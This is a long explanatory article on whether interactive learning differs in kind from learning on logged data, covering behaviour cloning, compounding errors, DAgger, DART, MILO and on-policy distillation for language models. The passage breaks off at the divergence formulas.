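# Whether interactive learning differs in kind from learning on logged behavioural data

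## How does learning from a log differ from learning by interacting?

Sequential decision-making is the branch of machine learning that deals with systems whose actions affect the situations in which they must act next. Engineers can train such a system on a fixed record of how others behaved, or they can let it act, observe the results and correct itself. Developers of robots, driving software, recommendation services and language models use both methods. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reasons for relying on records: exploration can be expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. The theoretical question is whether interaction provides information that no record can, or only provides the same information more efficiently.

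### States, actions and policies

When a person is learning to drive, the *state* at each moment includes the car's position in the lane, its speed and the positions of other traffic. The driver takes an *action*, such as turning the wheel a few degrees, and the next state depends on that action, the car, the road and the other drivers. A *policy* is a rule that says which action, or which probabilities over actions, to take in each state, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as one point for every second of safe driving and minus a thousand for a collision. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in one episode, so a ten-minute lesson with one decision a second has a horizon of 600.

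Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The probability of a whole episode is then a product:

P(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …) = P(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …

The learner controls only the π terms. The other terms describe the car and the road, and are usually unknown to the learner. The learner tries to find a policy with a high expected total reward. The model also covers the common case where the driver sees only part of the state, because of fog or a blind spot, and the policy has to work from observations.

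A driver's actions affect which states come next, whereas a program that sorts photographs has no influence on which photograph it sees next. Each driving policy therefore produces its own distribution of states. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) call this distribution d_π and define it as the probability of each state at step t when the learner has followed policy π up to that point, averaged over all the steps of the episode. An instructor's d_π puts almost all its weight on states in the middle of the lane, while the d_π of a novice who oversteers puts much more on states at the kerb. Ross and colleagues add that when the dynamics are unknown and complex, d_π can't be calculated and can only be sampled by running the policy. Data that come from the states or outputs of the learner's current policy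 are called *on-policy data*.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same vocabulary to language models, treating the prompt and the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the finished output as the episode. Each token becomes part of the next state, so a model's early choices affect the text it later has to continue.

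### Three kinds of log

A *log* is a fixed record of states, actions and sometimes outcomes, called offline data in the technical literature. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats learning from a log as the extreme case of *off-policy* learning, which is learning about one policy from data that another policy produced. In this case, the learner cannot add to the data and may not know which policy produced it.

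Some logs hold expert demonstrations, which are episodes recorded while an *expert* acted. The expert is the person or system whose behaviour the learner is meant to match. For the driver, the log would be footage of the instructor at the wheel, showing every movement of the hands and feet. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the problem formally. The learner receives complete expert episodes without any rewards, and has to find a policy whose expected total reward falls as little as possible short of the expert's. The expert need not be optimal. The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's recorded actions from the recorded states, just as one would train a program to label photographs.

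Other logs record both good and bad behaviour, along with its outcomes. For example, an insurer with tracking devices in ten thousand cars has a log of good driving, bad driving and occasional collisions. In a medical example from Levine and colleagues, the log consists of real patients' treatment histories, the actions are the tests and treatments that physicians chose, and the observations are symptoms and test results. Because these logs include outcomes, a learner can try to do better than the people in them instead of only imitating them. To do so, it has to guess what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and the quality of that guess depends heavily on what the log contains.

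Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, arrange logs along a spectrum from pure expert data to data that cover all states and actions, including actions an expert would never take. Real datasets often fall somewhere in between, and their users often do not know where. A log's position is given by C*, the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy would visit a pair to how often the pair appears in the log. If the log comes from the best policy itself, C* equals 1. If every pair makes up at least one per cent of the log, C* cannot exceed 100. If the log lacks a pair that the best policy would use, C* is infinite. C* is a measure of *coverage*, the extent to which a log contains the states and actions that the learner needs to know about.

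In a third group of logs, a randomised policy chose the actions. Online shops produce many such logs. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020), each entry consists of a context (such as a visitor's demographic profile), an action (the fashion item on display) and a reward (whether the visitor clicked), and the shop's policy gave every item a stated probability of appearing. These decisions have a horizon of one, since the item shown to one visitor has no effect on who visits next. The simplest case is the A/B test in *An Opportunistic Bandit Approach for User Interface Experimentation* (2020), where each of K options had the same probability, 1/K. In most other randomised logs the probabilities vary from entry to entry, and whoever keeps the log must record them. This practice was slow to spread. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) presented what it described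 as the first public dataset for this type of learning with accurately recorded probabilities.

Learning from a randomised log differs from learning by passive observation because the log records interventions. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. For example, a coin toss might decide which of two routes a driver takes. A learner that later reads the log has the results of an experiment, even though it made none of the tosses.

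### Three kinds of interaction

In *interactive learning*, the learner's choices affect which data it receives next. Much of the literature calls this online learning. The feedback the learner receives varies greatly between setups.

One arrangement is to ask an expert what to do in the states that the learner itself reaches, because copied policies tend to drift into states that the expert's record does not contain. It resembles a driving lesson in which the novice drives and the instructor keeps naming the action he would have taken. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts with a policy that imitates the expert's own episodes. That policy then acts, the expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches, and the algorithm adds these pairs to the dataset. A new policy trains on the whole dataset, and the cycle repeats. In one of their tests, a racing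 game, a human expert supplied a steering value between −1 and 1 for each image on the screen. DAgger uses no reward. Foster and colleagues write an episode under this arrangement as a list of triples: the state, the action that the learner took, and the action that the expert would have taken.

A learner can also do without the expert and learn by trying actions and seeing the results, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, the driver goes alone to an empty car park and finds out how sharply the brakes bite. At each step the learner observes the state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a next state. It sees only the result of the action it took, so it has a reason to try actions that don't currently look best, often by choosing at random on a small fraction of steps. The learner finds out what its actions lead to, whereas an instructor would advise it on what to do.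 Neither kind of feedback can simply replace the other, because a driver may know precisely how the car behaves and have no idea who has priority at a junction.

The most powerful arrangement lets the learner choose its experiments. On a skid pan, the driver can set the speed to 50 kilometres an hour, wet the surface and brake hard without waiting for rain. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) formalises this with *queries*. A query is a state-action pair that the learner submits to find out what follows. The learner may name the pairs directly, or it may name a starting state, a policy and a length, and receive every pair that the policy would reach from there. Naming pairs directly gives finer control. But when the learner does not know how one state leads to another, it can learn more by following a policy, because the environment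 determines each next state and the path therefore shows connections that isolated pairs leave out.

### Replay buffers and rounds

Many systems don't fit either description neatly. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which they draw training examples. The learner fills the buffer itself and trains on data from every policy it has had so far. A snapshot of the buffer at any point would have the same form as a log. Buffers can also include data from other sources. The one in *RL Token* (2026), a method for refining robot skills, combines data from a pretrained policy, from the learner and from humans who took over the controls remotely.

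Zhao and colleagues separate two distinctions that are often confused. Data are on-policy or off-policy depending on whose behaviour they record, while learning is online or offline depending on whether new data keep arriving. A learner with a replay buffer trains largely off-policy but is still interactive, because its actions determine what data enter the buffer later.

Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, make the same distinction by counting how many different policies collect data during training, calling each one a deployment. A fixed dataset counts as a single deployment. Soft Actor-Critic, a popular algorithm with a replay buffer, collects one sample per update, which amounts to between 100,000 and a million deployments on standard benchmarks. A learner with I deployments of B samples each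 uses I × B samples in all, but deployments can be limited even when samples are plentiful. A hospital, for example, may have plenty of patients but be unwilling to approve a new treatment policy more than a handful of times.

Some methods collect data in a few rounds, which places them between one deployment and a million. Johnson and colleagues describe the whole range with K, the number of batches in which the learner gathers n data points. The learner sees a batch's feedback only when the batch is complete. K = 1 is the offline case, and K = n is full adaptivity, with every choice informed by all earlier results. Clinical trials fall in between because investigators treat a group of patients at the same time, then revise the allocation for the next group once the outcomes are in. Older literature distinguishes "pure" from "growing" batch learning for much the same reason.

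Even at K = 1, the learner in this model chooses its own queries, which most learners working from a log cannot do, but it must choose them before getting any feedback. A learner can therefore have the ability to choose its data without the ability to base those choices on earlier data.

The training method is a poor guide to whether a system learns from a log or by interacting. In *VLAW* (2026), a robot policy improves over repeated batches of real-world trials, supplemented with synthetic data from a learned model of the environment. Each update is supervised fine-tuning, the same type of procedure one would use on recorded demonstrations. The process is still interactive, because the data depend on what the robot did in the previous round.

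### What would make it a difference in kind?

"Different in kind" could mean at least three things, and each calls for its own test.

The test of *information* is whether interaction can answer a question that a log from a stated source cannot, however large the log is. For example, an unlimited log of one instructor's summer driving fits equally well with two cars that behave identically on dry roads but differently on ice, whereas an afternoon of driving on a frozen car park would tell them apart. The source has to be stated because a log from a winter driver would also settle the question. The source includes the choice of what to record as well as the person being recorded. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) discusses driving demonstrations in which the learner receives the speeds and positions of nearby cars but not the tail light of the car in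 front, to which the demonstrator was reacting. A log that included the tail light would come from a different source, even with the same driver on the same road. Showing that one particular log cannot answer a question is therefore a much weaker finding than showing that no log could.

Where both routes lead to the answer, the test of *sample efficiency* is whether they need very different numbers of samples. How the numbers grow matters more than any single figure. Johnson and colleagues call a learner sample-efficient if the number of queries it needs is at most polynomial in d, the number of features that describe a state and action. With d = 30, a learner that needs d² queries needs 900, and one that needs 2 to the power d needs over a billion. Formally this is a difference of degree, but in practice it is large enough to treat as a difference in kind. In their model, each query returns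 the full probabilities of what follows, as if the learner had repeated it infinitely often, so any remaining difference between two learners cannot come from noisy samples. Foster and colleagues ask whether access to an expert during training truly reduces the number of samples needed for imitation, or whether existing algorithms and proofs merely make poor use of the log. The answer also depends on whether one counts samples, deployments or hours of an expert's attention.

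The test of *process* holds the data constant. One learner chooses its actions, and a second, which psychologists and computer scientists call a *yoked learner*, receives exactly the same experience in the same order but has no control over it. If the two end up with different abilities, the content of the data cannot explain the difference. The cause would have to be control itself, or the fit between the experience and the learner whose mistakes shaped it.

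The answer may depend on whether we compare the information available, the amount of data and effort needed, or the learning process itself. Suppose a log contains everything a driver needs to know about skids, but skids are so rare in it that a learner would need a million hours of footage to see enough of them. An hour on the skid pan would then add no new information, but it would save the learner a great deal of footage. To find out whether the learning process differs, someone would have to play that hour back to a learner who had not been driving. The standard reply to every claim for interaction is that one can record it and replay it as data. That reply directly addresses information and process, but it doesn't reduce the effort of making the recording.

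## Why does a policy copied from a log drift away from what it copied?

A cloned policy can match 99 of every 100 recorded actions and still fail soon after it starts to act. Engineers usually test a trained predictor on records held back from training, which is a fair test if the predictor will later receive similar inputs. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that imitation breaks this condition, because the policy's own actions influence the states on which it will be tested.

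### From one small error to many

Suppose behaviour cloning has produced a driving policy from an instructor's log. In nearly all the recorded states, the car is close to the middle of the lane. On a straight road the policy steers slightly too far left, and a second later the car is thirty centimetres off centre. The log contains few such states, so the policy's next action is less reliable and the car moves further left. The log has no examples near the kerb, because the instructor never let the car get there. The policy's actions there depend on how the training procedure happened to extrapolate from the middle of the lane.

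*Covariate shift* is a difference between the states a policy was trained on and the states it encounters when it acts. In this example, an error causes the shift, and the shift makes further errors more likely, which is why researchers call these compounding errors. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) cite an early case that Pomerleau described in 1989, in which a self-driving car steered towards the edge of the road and could not recover.

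The feedback can also run through the policy's inputs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car whose policy takes its own previous action as an input. In the log, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so the policy learns to repeat its previous action. If it brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking. This is also an example of relying on a misleading cue, which a later section discusses.

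### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage. Give every step a cost between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the expected total cost of policy π over H steps. Let ε be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in a state drawn from the expert's own episodes. This is the error rate that held-back records would show. The bound is:

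J(π) ≤ J(expert) + H²ε

To derive it, imagine the expert and the policy starting in two identical cars, with the same traffic and the same luck. The cars do exactly the same thing until the first disagreement. Up to that point the policy has met only states from the expert's episode, so the probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε_t, the error rate on the expert's states at step t. After that, the log tells us nothing about how the policy will behave. In the worst case, step t and every later step cost 1 more than they would have cost the expert, which makes H − t + 1 steps in all. Adding up the possibilities gives:

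extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t · (H − t + 1) ≤ H · Σ ε_t = H · Hε = H²ε

One factor of H counts the opportunities to make a first error, and the other counts the steps that such an error can spoil.

Take a policy with an error rate of 0.01 and an episode of 100 steps. If there is no recovery, the step with the first error is lost and so is every step after it. Step t is therefore lost with probability 1 − 0.99^t, and summing this over the 100 steps gives about 37 lost steps on average. If each error costs only the step on which it happens, the average loss is 100 × 0.01, or 1 step. The same arithmetic for other horizons gives:

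| Horizon | Steps lost, no recovery | Steps lost, one per error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 114 | 2 |

When the horizon doubles from 10 to 20 steps, the loss without recovery grows almost fourfold, as expected if loss grows with the square of the horizon. The growth slows at longer horizons because a policy can't lose more steps than the episode has. For the same reason, the bound H²ε is loose at a horizon of 100, where it equals 100 steps, the whole episode.

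Quadratic growth does occur in some problems, however. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction takes the previous one as input. The expected number of mistakes is H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. This formula would follow if every slip inverted all later outputs until another slip inverted them back. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, it gives about 29 mistakes, whereas the error rate alone would suggest one. These are worst cases, and Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, report a later analysis of cloning in which the quadratic gap can vanish.

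### How DAgger works

DAgger adds the missing states to the training data by having the expert label the states the learner reaches. In the driving example, the first policy drifts to the kerb, the instructor labels the states there "steer right", and the second policy trains on these labels and the original log. After the last round of acting, labelling and retraining, the algorithm returns the policy that did best on a validation test.

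The first few policies can be so poor that they mostly visit states no later policy will reach. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert choose the action on a random fraction of steps, which they reduce each round.

DAgger's guarantee rests on an error rate measured in a different place. Let ε now be the rate of disagreement in the states that the policy itself visits. Consider a drive in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. With t = 0 this is the expert's own drive, and with t = H it is the policy's. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, taken in a state that the policy reached, and the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert acts from the next step on. Each move of the handover adds at most u times the probability of disagreement at that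 step, and there are H moves, so:

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uHε

The loss now grows in proportion to the horizon H, as long as u does not grow with H. This condition is called *recoverability*, and it means the expert can correct a mistake with little further loss. An expert can easily bring back a car that has drifted half a metre, so u is small. If the policy has driven the car off a bridge, the expert can't recover, so u can be as large as H and the bound returns to H²ε.

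Spencer and colleagues illustrate the condition with three small environments, each with one good state that incurs no loss and other states that incur a loss of 1 per step. DAgger's total loss is of order Hε where the expert can return to the good state in one step, kHε where the return takes k steps, and H²ε where no return is possible. Behaviour cloning's total loss is of order H²ε in all three environments, even the one where a single correct action would lead back to the good state. The expert's log contains only the good state, so it gives the cloned policy no example of that action.

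To show that repeated rounds produce a policy with a low error rate in its own states, Ross and colleagues use a result about *no-regret* algorithms. Such an algorithm picks a policy in each round, then learns that policy's loss. Over many rounds, its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. In DAgger, the loss in a round is the disagreement with the expert in the states the current policy reached. Retraining on all past data has the no-regret property if the loss function is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. If the average loss is low, at least one of the policies must have a low loss in the states it visits. With unlimited episodes in each round, the number of rounds required is roughly proportional to uH.

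The guarantee depends on how well one policy can fit the pooled data. A policy with few parameters may match the instructor well in the middle of the lane but have no parameter values that also work at the kerb. Its error rate would then be higher on DAgger's data than on the log, so comparing only H² with uH would overstate the improvement.

Recoverability still matters in newer theory. Li and Zhang study a variant of DAgger in which the expert labels one state per round instead of a whole episode. They prove that the variant needs less labelling than cloning if mistakes are easy to recover from and an interactive label costs little more than a recorded one.

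### The experiments of 2011

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In one of the games, Super Tux Kart, the kart raced on a floating track and could fall off at any point. The policy was a linear function of the pixel colours in a 25 × 19 image, and it set the steering five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Behaviour cloning did not improve as the human expert recorded more laps, since the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. With a policy trained by SMILe, an earlier interactive method by Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never let the kart fall off.

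In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner saw only features of the screen and chose which of four buttons to press. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and the score was the average distance Mario covered before dying, finishing or running out of time. DAgger reached 2,980 in its simplest form, and 3,030 when the expert shared the controls in early rounds. Cloning levelled off well below this, and its Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the log had no examples of getting free from close up.

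The handwriting task was to read words one letter at a time, using each predicted letter as a clue to the next. A program that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain was smaller than in the games, which fits the theory, because only 26 of the program's 154 features, those encoding the previous letter, depended on its own earlier output.

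All the learners in these experiments were linear models, which could not have reproduced their experts exactly. More flexible learners may have less trouble. Spencer and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train policies on seven standard control tasks, with 25 expert episodes for each, and nearly every policy scored within the expert's margin of error. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the cloned policy scored 4,605 and the expert 4,487. The researchers concluded that such benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers see in real robots and cars.

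### When is an interactive expert necessary?

According to Spencer and colleagues, these mixed results depend on whether the learner's class of policies can represent the expert's policy (a condition called *realizability*) and whether the expert visits every state the learner will visit.

If realizability holds, more data can drive ε, and therefore H²ε, towards zero. If it fails and the learner reaches states the expert never visits, they hold that an interactive expert is unavoidable, because the log has no examples of how to recover. They suspect that many real problems fall in between, where the learner can't copy the expert perfectly but the expert's episodes are varied enough to cover the learner's mistakes.

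ALICE, a family of algorithms proposed for this middle case, uses a fixed expert log and a simulator. The simulator shows which states the current policy reaches. One version of ALICE then gives more weight to recorded expert actions in states that the policy visits more often than the expert did. If the weights are accurate, the loss grows linearly with the horizon without further queries to the expert, though the learner still has to interact with the simulator.

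### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Asking the expert for labels also has practical drawbacks. Laskey and colleagues note that people find the labelling tedious, that a half-trained robot may wander into dangerous states, and that constant retraining takes a lot of computation. Their method, DART, has the expert operate the robot and adds noise to the expert's commands. An instructor driving with a slightly unreliable steering wheel would keep drifting and correcting, and the log would record the corrections.

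The noise should resemble the errors that the trained policy will make, which nobody knows until training is over. DART therefore estimates those errors in rounds. The expert records some demonstrations with an initial level of noise, and the algorithm trains a policy on them. It then compares the policy's actions with the expert's on recorded states, shapes the noise to match the differences, and scales it to a guess of the final policy's error. The expert records the next batch with the new noise. The learner's policy never acts while the expert is recording.

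Laskey and colleagues prove that the covariate shift, measured as extra loss over the episode, is at most H × √(D/2). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's episodes differ from the recorded ones. Without noise, D is infinite if the policy does something the expert would never do. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability, which makes D finite. The extra loss can't exceed H in any case, so the bound improves on that limit only when D is below 2.

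The experimental results are stronger. DART matched DAgger on four simulated walking and running tasks. On the hardest, a humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time, and its noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies DAgger ran in training got over 80% less reward than the expert. Four people taught a real Toyota robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. The robot succeeded in 79% of trials with DART and 49% with behaviour cloning. When the researchers doubled their guess of the final error, success fell to 72%, perhaps because the noise was too strong for the people controlling the robot.

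DART depends on that guess and on the expert behaving normally despite the noise. Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that human experts may not. They also expect no benefit from DART if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

Whether DART counts as interactive is open to dispute. The paper that introduced it calls it off-policy, while *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the methods with an interactive expert. The learner's errors influence later data through the noise level, but in the cupboard experiment this happened only once, after the first ten demonstrations. Someone who guessed the right noise in advance could have recorded everything in a single session, producing an ordinary log of a noisier demonstrator. The guess would have to be good, though, because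 in the simulated tasks, noise of a fixed size in all directions performed poorly and led to unsafe policies.

### Using a second log

Chang and colleagues' method, MILO, needs neither an interactive expert nor a simulator. It uses a small set of the expert's states and actions together with a large log from some other policy, possibly a much worse one. The large log shows what happens after each action, though not what the expert would do.

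MILO first uses the large log to train several models of the environment. Where the models disagree, the log probably contains little relevant data, so the algorithm penalises those states and actions. It then searches for a policy that, when run inside the learned model, visits the same states and takes the same actions as the expert while avoiding the penalties. A driving policy could learn this way that steering left near the right-hand kerb brings the car back to the instructor's part of the road, even if the log only shows a bad driver going near the kerb.

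The method relies on *partial coverage*. The large log must include the states and actions that the expert uses, though it need not include everything else. In terms of the ratio C* from the previous section, with the expert in place of the best policy, C* must be finite. Realizability must hold for the policy, the environment and the cost function, which means that the learner's candidates for each must include the true one. The learned model must also be *calibrated*, so that its stated margin of error at every state and action really does contain the error. Under these assumptions, with high probability:

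extra cost ≤ 8H² · E[min(σ, 1)] + 2H · √(log(2|F|/δ) / (2n))

Here σ is the model's margin of error averaged over the expert's states and actions, |F| is the number of candidate cost functions, n is the number of expert examples, and δ sets the confidence level. The first term contains H², but it shrinks to zero as the large log grows. The second term depends on the scarce expert data and is linear in H. Unlike the guarantee for DAgger, this one doesn't require recoverability. A policy with information about where the bridge ends can avoid driving off it, so it matters less that the expert couldn't repair the mistake.

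Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated robots. Each large log had a million samples from policies that scored between 25% and 66% of the expert's level. MILO came close to the expert on three robots and beat behaviour cloning on all five. Cloning can imitate these experts from a single full episode, so the researchers deliberately made the comparison harder for it by giving every method a much smaller random sample of expert actions.

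They then replaced the large logs with logs from weaker policies, assuming that a weaker policy covers less of what the expert does. With policies about half as good as before, the score on HalfCheetah fell from 96% of the expert's level to 1%. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it stayed at 99%, and fell to 21% only when the log came from a random policy. A second log can therefore replace interaction only if it covers the right states, and a learner that cannot collect more data cannot fill the gaps. For learners that cannot represent the expert, *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) keeps the interaction and uses additional logged data to reduce the number of samples the interactive learner needs.

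## Does interaction still help when the log is used as well as it can be?

The bound H²ε limits how badly a cloned policy can do, given its error rate ε on the expert's states, but it doesn't rule out a learner doing better with the same log. Foster and colleagues found that much of the apparent advantage of interaction came from the way researchers had analysed cloning.

### Counting episodes instead of steps

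The older analysis combined two worst-case bounds. If a learner picks the best-fitting policy from |Π| candidates after n recorded episodes, its error rate per step, ε, is at most about log|Π|/n. An error rate of ε can cause a loss of up to H²ε, so the analysis bounded the loss at about H² · log|Π|/n. Either worst case can occur, but not both together. The error rate gets as high as log|Π|/n only if the policy goes wrong at almost every step of a few episodes, whereas the loss gets as high as H²ε only if the mistakes fall in different episodes and each one spoils the rest of its episode.

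Counting episodes gives a better answer. Suppose the expert is deterministic, which means it always takes the same action in the same state. Let p be the probability that a candidate policy disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. The chance that n recorded episodes contain no such disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. A candidate that matches the whole log therefore probably has a p of no more than about log|Π|/n, however long the episodes are. It also makes no difference to p whether the policy or the expert is driving, because the two do exactly the same thing until they first disagree. An episode with a disagreement costs at most R, the largest total reward that an episode can bring. With J now standing for expected total reward instead of cost, this gives:

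J(expert) − J(π) ≤ R · p ≲ R · log|Π| / n

If every step brings a reward between 0 and 1, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, as in DAgger's guarantee. If the only reward is one point for arriving safely, R equals 1 and the loss doesn't depend on the horizon.

With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 recorded episodes of 100 steps each, and a confidence level of 95%, p is at most ln(1,000/0.05)/1,000, or about 1%, so the policy loses at most about one step per episode on average. The older analysis gives a bound of 99 steps from the same log.

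This argument assumes that the learner matches every recorded action, which real training rarely achieves. If training leaves a few mistakes, a method that merely counts them can pick up the extra factor of H again. Foster and colleagues therefore use the *logarithmic loss*, which charges log(1/q) for a recorded action to which the policy gave probability q. An action with a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Adding up the logarithms over an episode is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the learner ends up with the policy that makes the recorded episodes, taken whole, most probable. Language models learn to predict the next token with the same loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies:

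J(expert) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound requires realizability and a deterministic expert. It grows linearly with H only if the learner uses the same policy, or the same set of parameters, at every time step, because otherwise log|Π| also grows with H.

Interaction cannot improve on this in the worst case. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which recovering from a wrong action loses at most 1 in reward. Every algorithm still loses at least a constant times H/n on some version of this problem, even if it can query the expert and knows how the environment works. If the expert is stochastic, the worst case is harder, and the number of episodes required can grow with H², even for interactive learners.

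### Does the horizon matter in practice?

Foster and colleagues tested cloning at horizons from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari game where the player shoots enemies. They gave each learner the same network architecture as its expert so that realizability held, and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed at 1. In Walker2d, the loss hardly changed with the horizon. In BeamRider, it fell slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer episodes contain more examples.

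The results for text were less clear. A small language model had to close every open bracket in a sequence in the right order. With the number of demonstrations held constant, its failure rate rose with the horizon. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy. They found that the size of the expert network's weights, a rough measure of complexity, also rose with the horizon. Both the failure rate and the weight size rose less in a car-navigation task. The explanation fits the theory, but the measure is too rough to rule out other causes. The experiments also tested only cloning, so they don't show whether an interactive learner would have done better on the brackets.

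### A separate policy for every step

This result depends heavily on sharing one policy across time. Suppose the learner instead trains a separate policy for each of the 600 steps in a driving lesson, choosing each from k candidates. There are k^600 combinations, so log|Π| equals 600 · log k. The bound for cloning then contains H² again, while a version of DAgger with logarithmic loss has a bound of order uH · log k/n, where u is the cost of repairing one mistake.

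According to Foster and colleagues, Rajaraman and colleagues had already proved in 2020 and 2021 that this gap exists for problems with a small table of states and a separate policy at each step. The two results are compatible because they concern different classes of policy. Foster and colleagues' case is more relevant to engineers because nearly all applied work on imitation shares parameters across steps.

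### Continuous actions

A driver chooses a steering angle from a continuous range, whereas a BeamRider player chooses one of nine buttons. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, explain why counting disagreements fails for steering angles. Given n exact examples of a function that changes gradually between 0 and 1, a learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but it will almost never produce exactly the right value at a new point. As n grows, its average error shrinks towards zero, but its probability p of disagreeing stays at 1, so the bound R · p equals R, the worst possible loss.

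Small errors might be harmless in a system that settles down by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore study systems that are *exponentially stable*, which means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. Their learners produce *simple* policies, which respond smoothly to the current state and add the same random noise, if any, everywhere. They construct a family of problems in which a learner can match the expert's actions on the expert's states to within an error of order e, yet any learner restricted to simple policies has, on at least one problem in the family, an extra cost of at least:

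C · min(1.05^H · e, 1/(ML²))

Here C is a constant, and L and M limit how sharply the policy can change from state to state. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. However, the extra cost implied by the formula stops growing when it reaches the second term. In versions of the problem where e shrinks as 1/n, the learner would need twice as many demonstrations for every 14 additional steps to keep the formula's value constant.

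An example with two cars shows where the growth comes from. The cars respond differently to the wheel, and each has its own expert. Either car becomes steady if left alone, and each expert keeps its own car steady. But that expert's corrections would make the other car swing more and more widely. The learner has too little data to tell which car it is driving. Leaving the wheel alone would be safe but would imitate the expert poorly. If the learner follows the recorded actions closely with a simple policy, it destabilises one of the two cars.

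This limit applies to every method that learns from the expert's log alone, including methods that are given the rewards, but more elaborate policies can avoid it. In a simulation of the hard system, an ordinary cloned network's errors grew steadily. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and it improved again when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also remove the problem, which is consistent with DART's success with noisy demonstrations. But if the system is unstable, no method that uses only the expert's log can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

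The learner here lacks information about the car. If it knew how the car responded, it could rule out every policy that makes the car swing, so a few trial drives might help even without an expert present. Simchowitz and colleagues don't prove that interaction solves the problem, and the exponential case may not be typical. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and cloning worked well on it.

### When the student cannot copy the expert

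Realizability is a strong assumption when a small network learns from a large one. Foster and colleagues note that if even the best candidate policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε₀ of the expert's steps, a cloning method that counts mistakes can lose up to about R · H · ε₀, however long the log is. Under a stricter definition of misfit, the logarithmic loss avoids the factor of H. The effect therefore depends on how the expert's policy differs from those the learner can represent.

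Matching the expert as closely as possible may also be the wrong goal. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 result by Rohatgi and colleagues, who showed that a modified form of cloning approaches the expert's distribution of outputs as sample-efficiently as possible, even under misspecification. If a log is enough for that, interaction must help in some other way, and Zhang and colleagues propose that it helps the learner find the policy with the highest reward.

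To show how much the two goals can differ, they compare DeepSeek-R1-0528, a very large language model, with an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its outputs. Both models answered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The shares of responses containing the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, and the distributions of response length differed by 30% on a scale where 100% means no overlap. The models' accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points.

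### On-policy distillation

Developers often train a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the student clones a log of the teacher's responses. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own responses, and the teacher model computes how probable each would have been under its own policy. The two methods minimise different forms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that appeared in DART's bound. For a response y, let T(y) be its probability under the teacher and S(y) its probability under the student:

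forward KL = Σ T(y) · log(T(y)/S(y))

reverse KL = Σ S(y) · log(S(y)/T(y))

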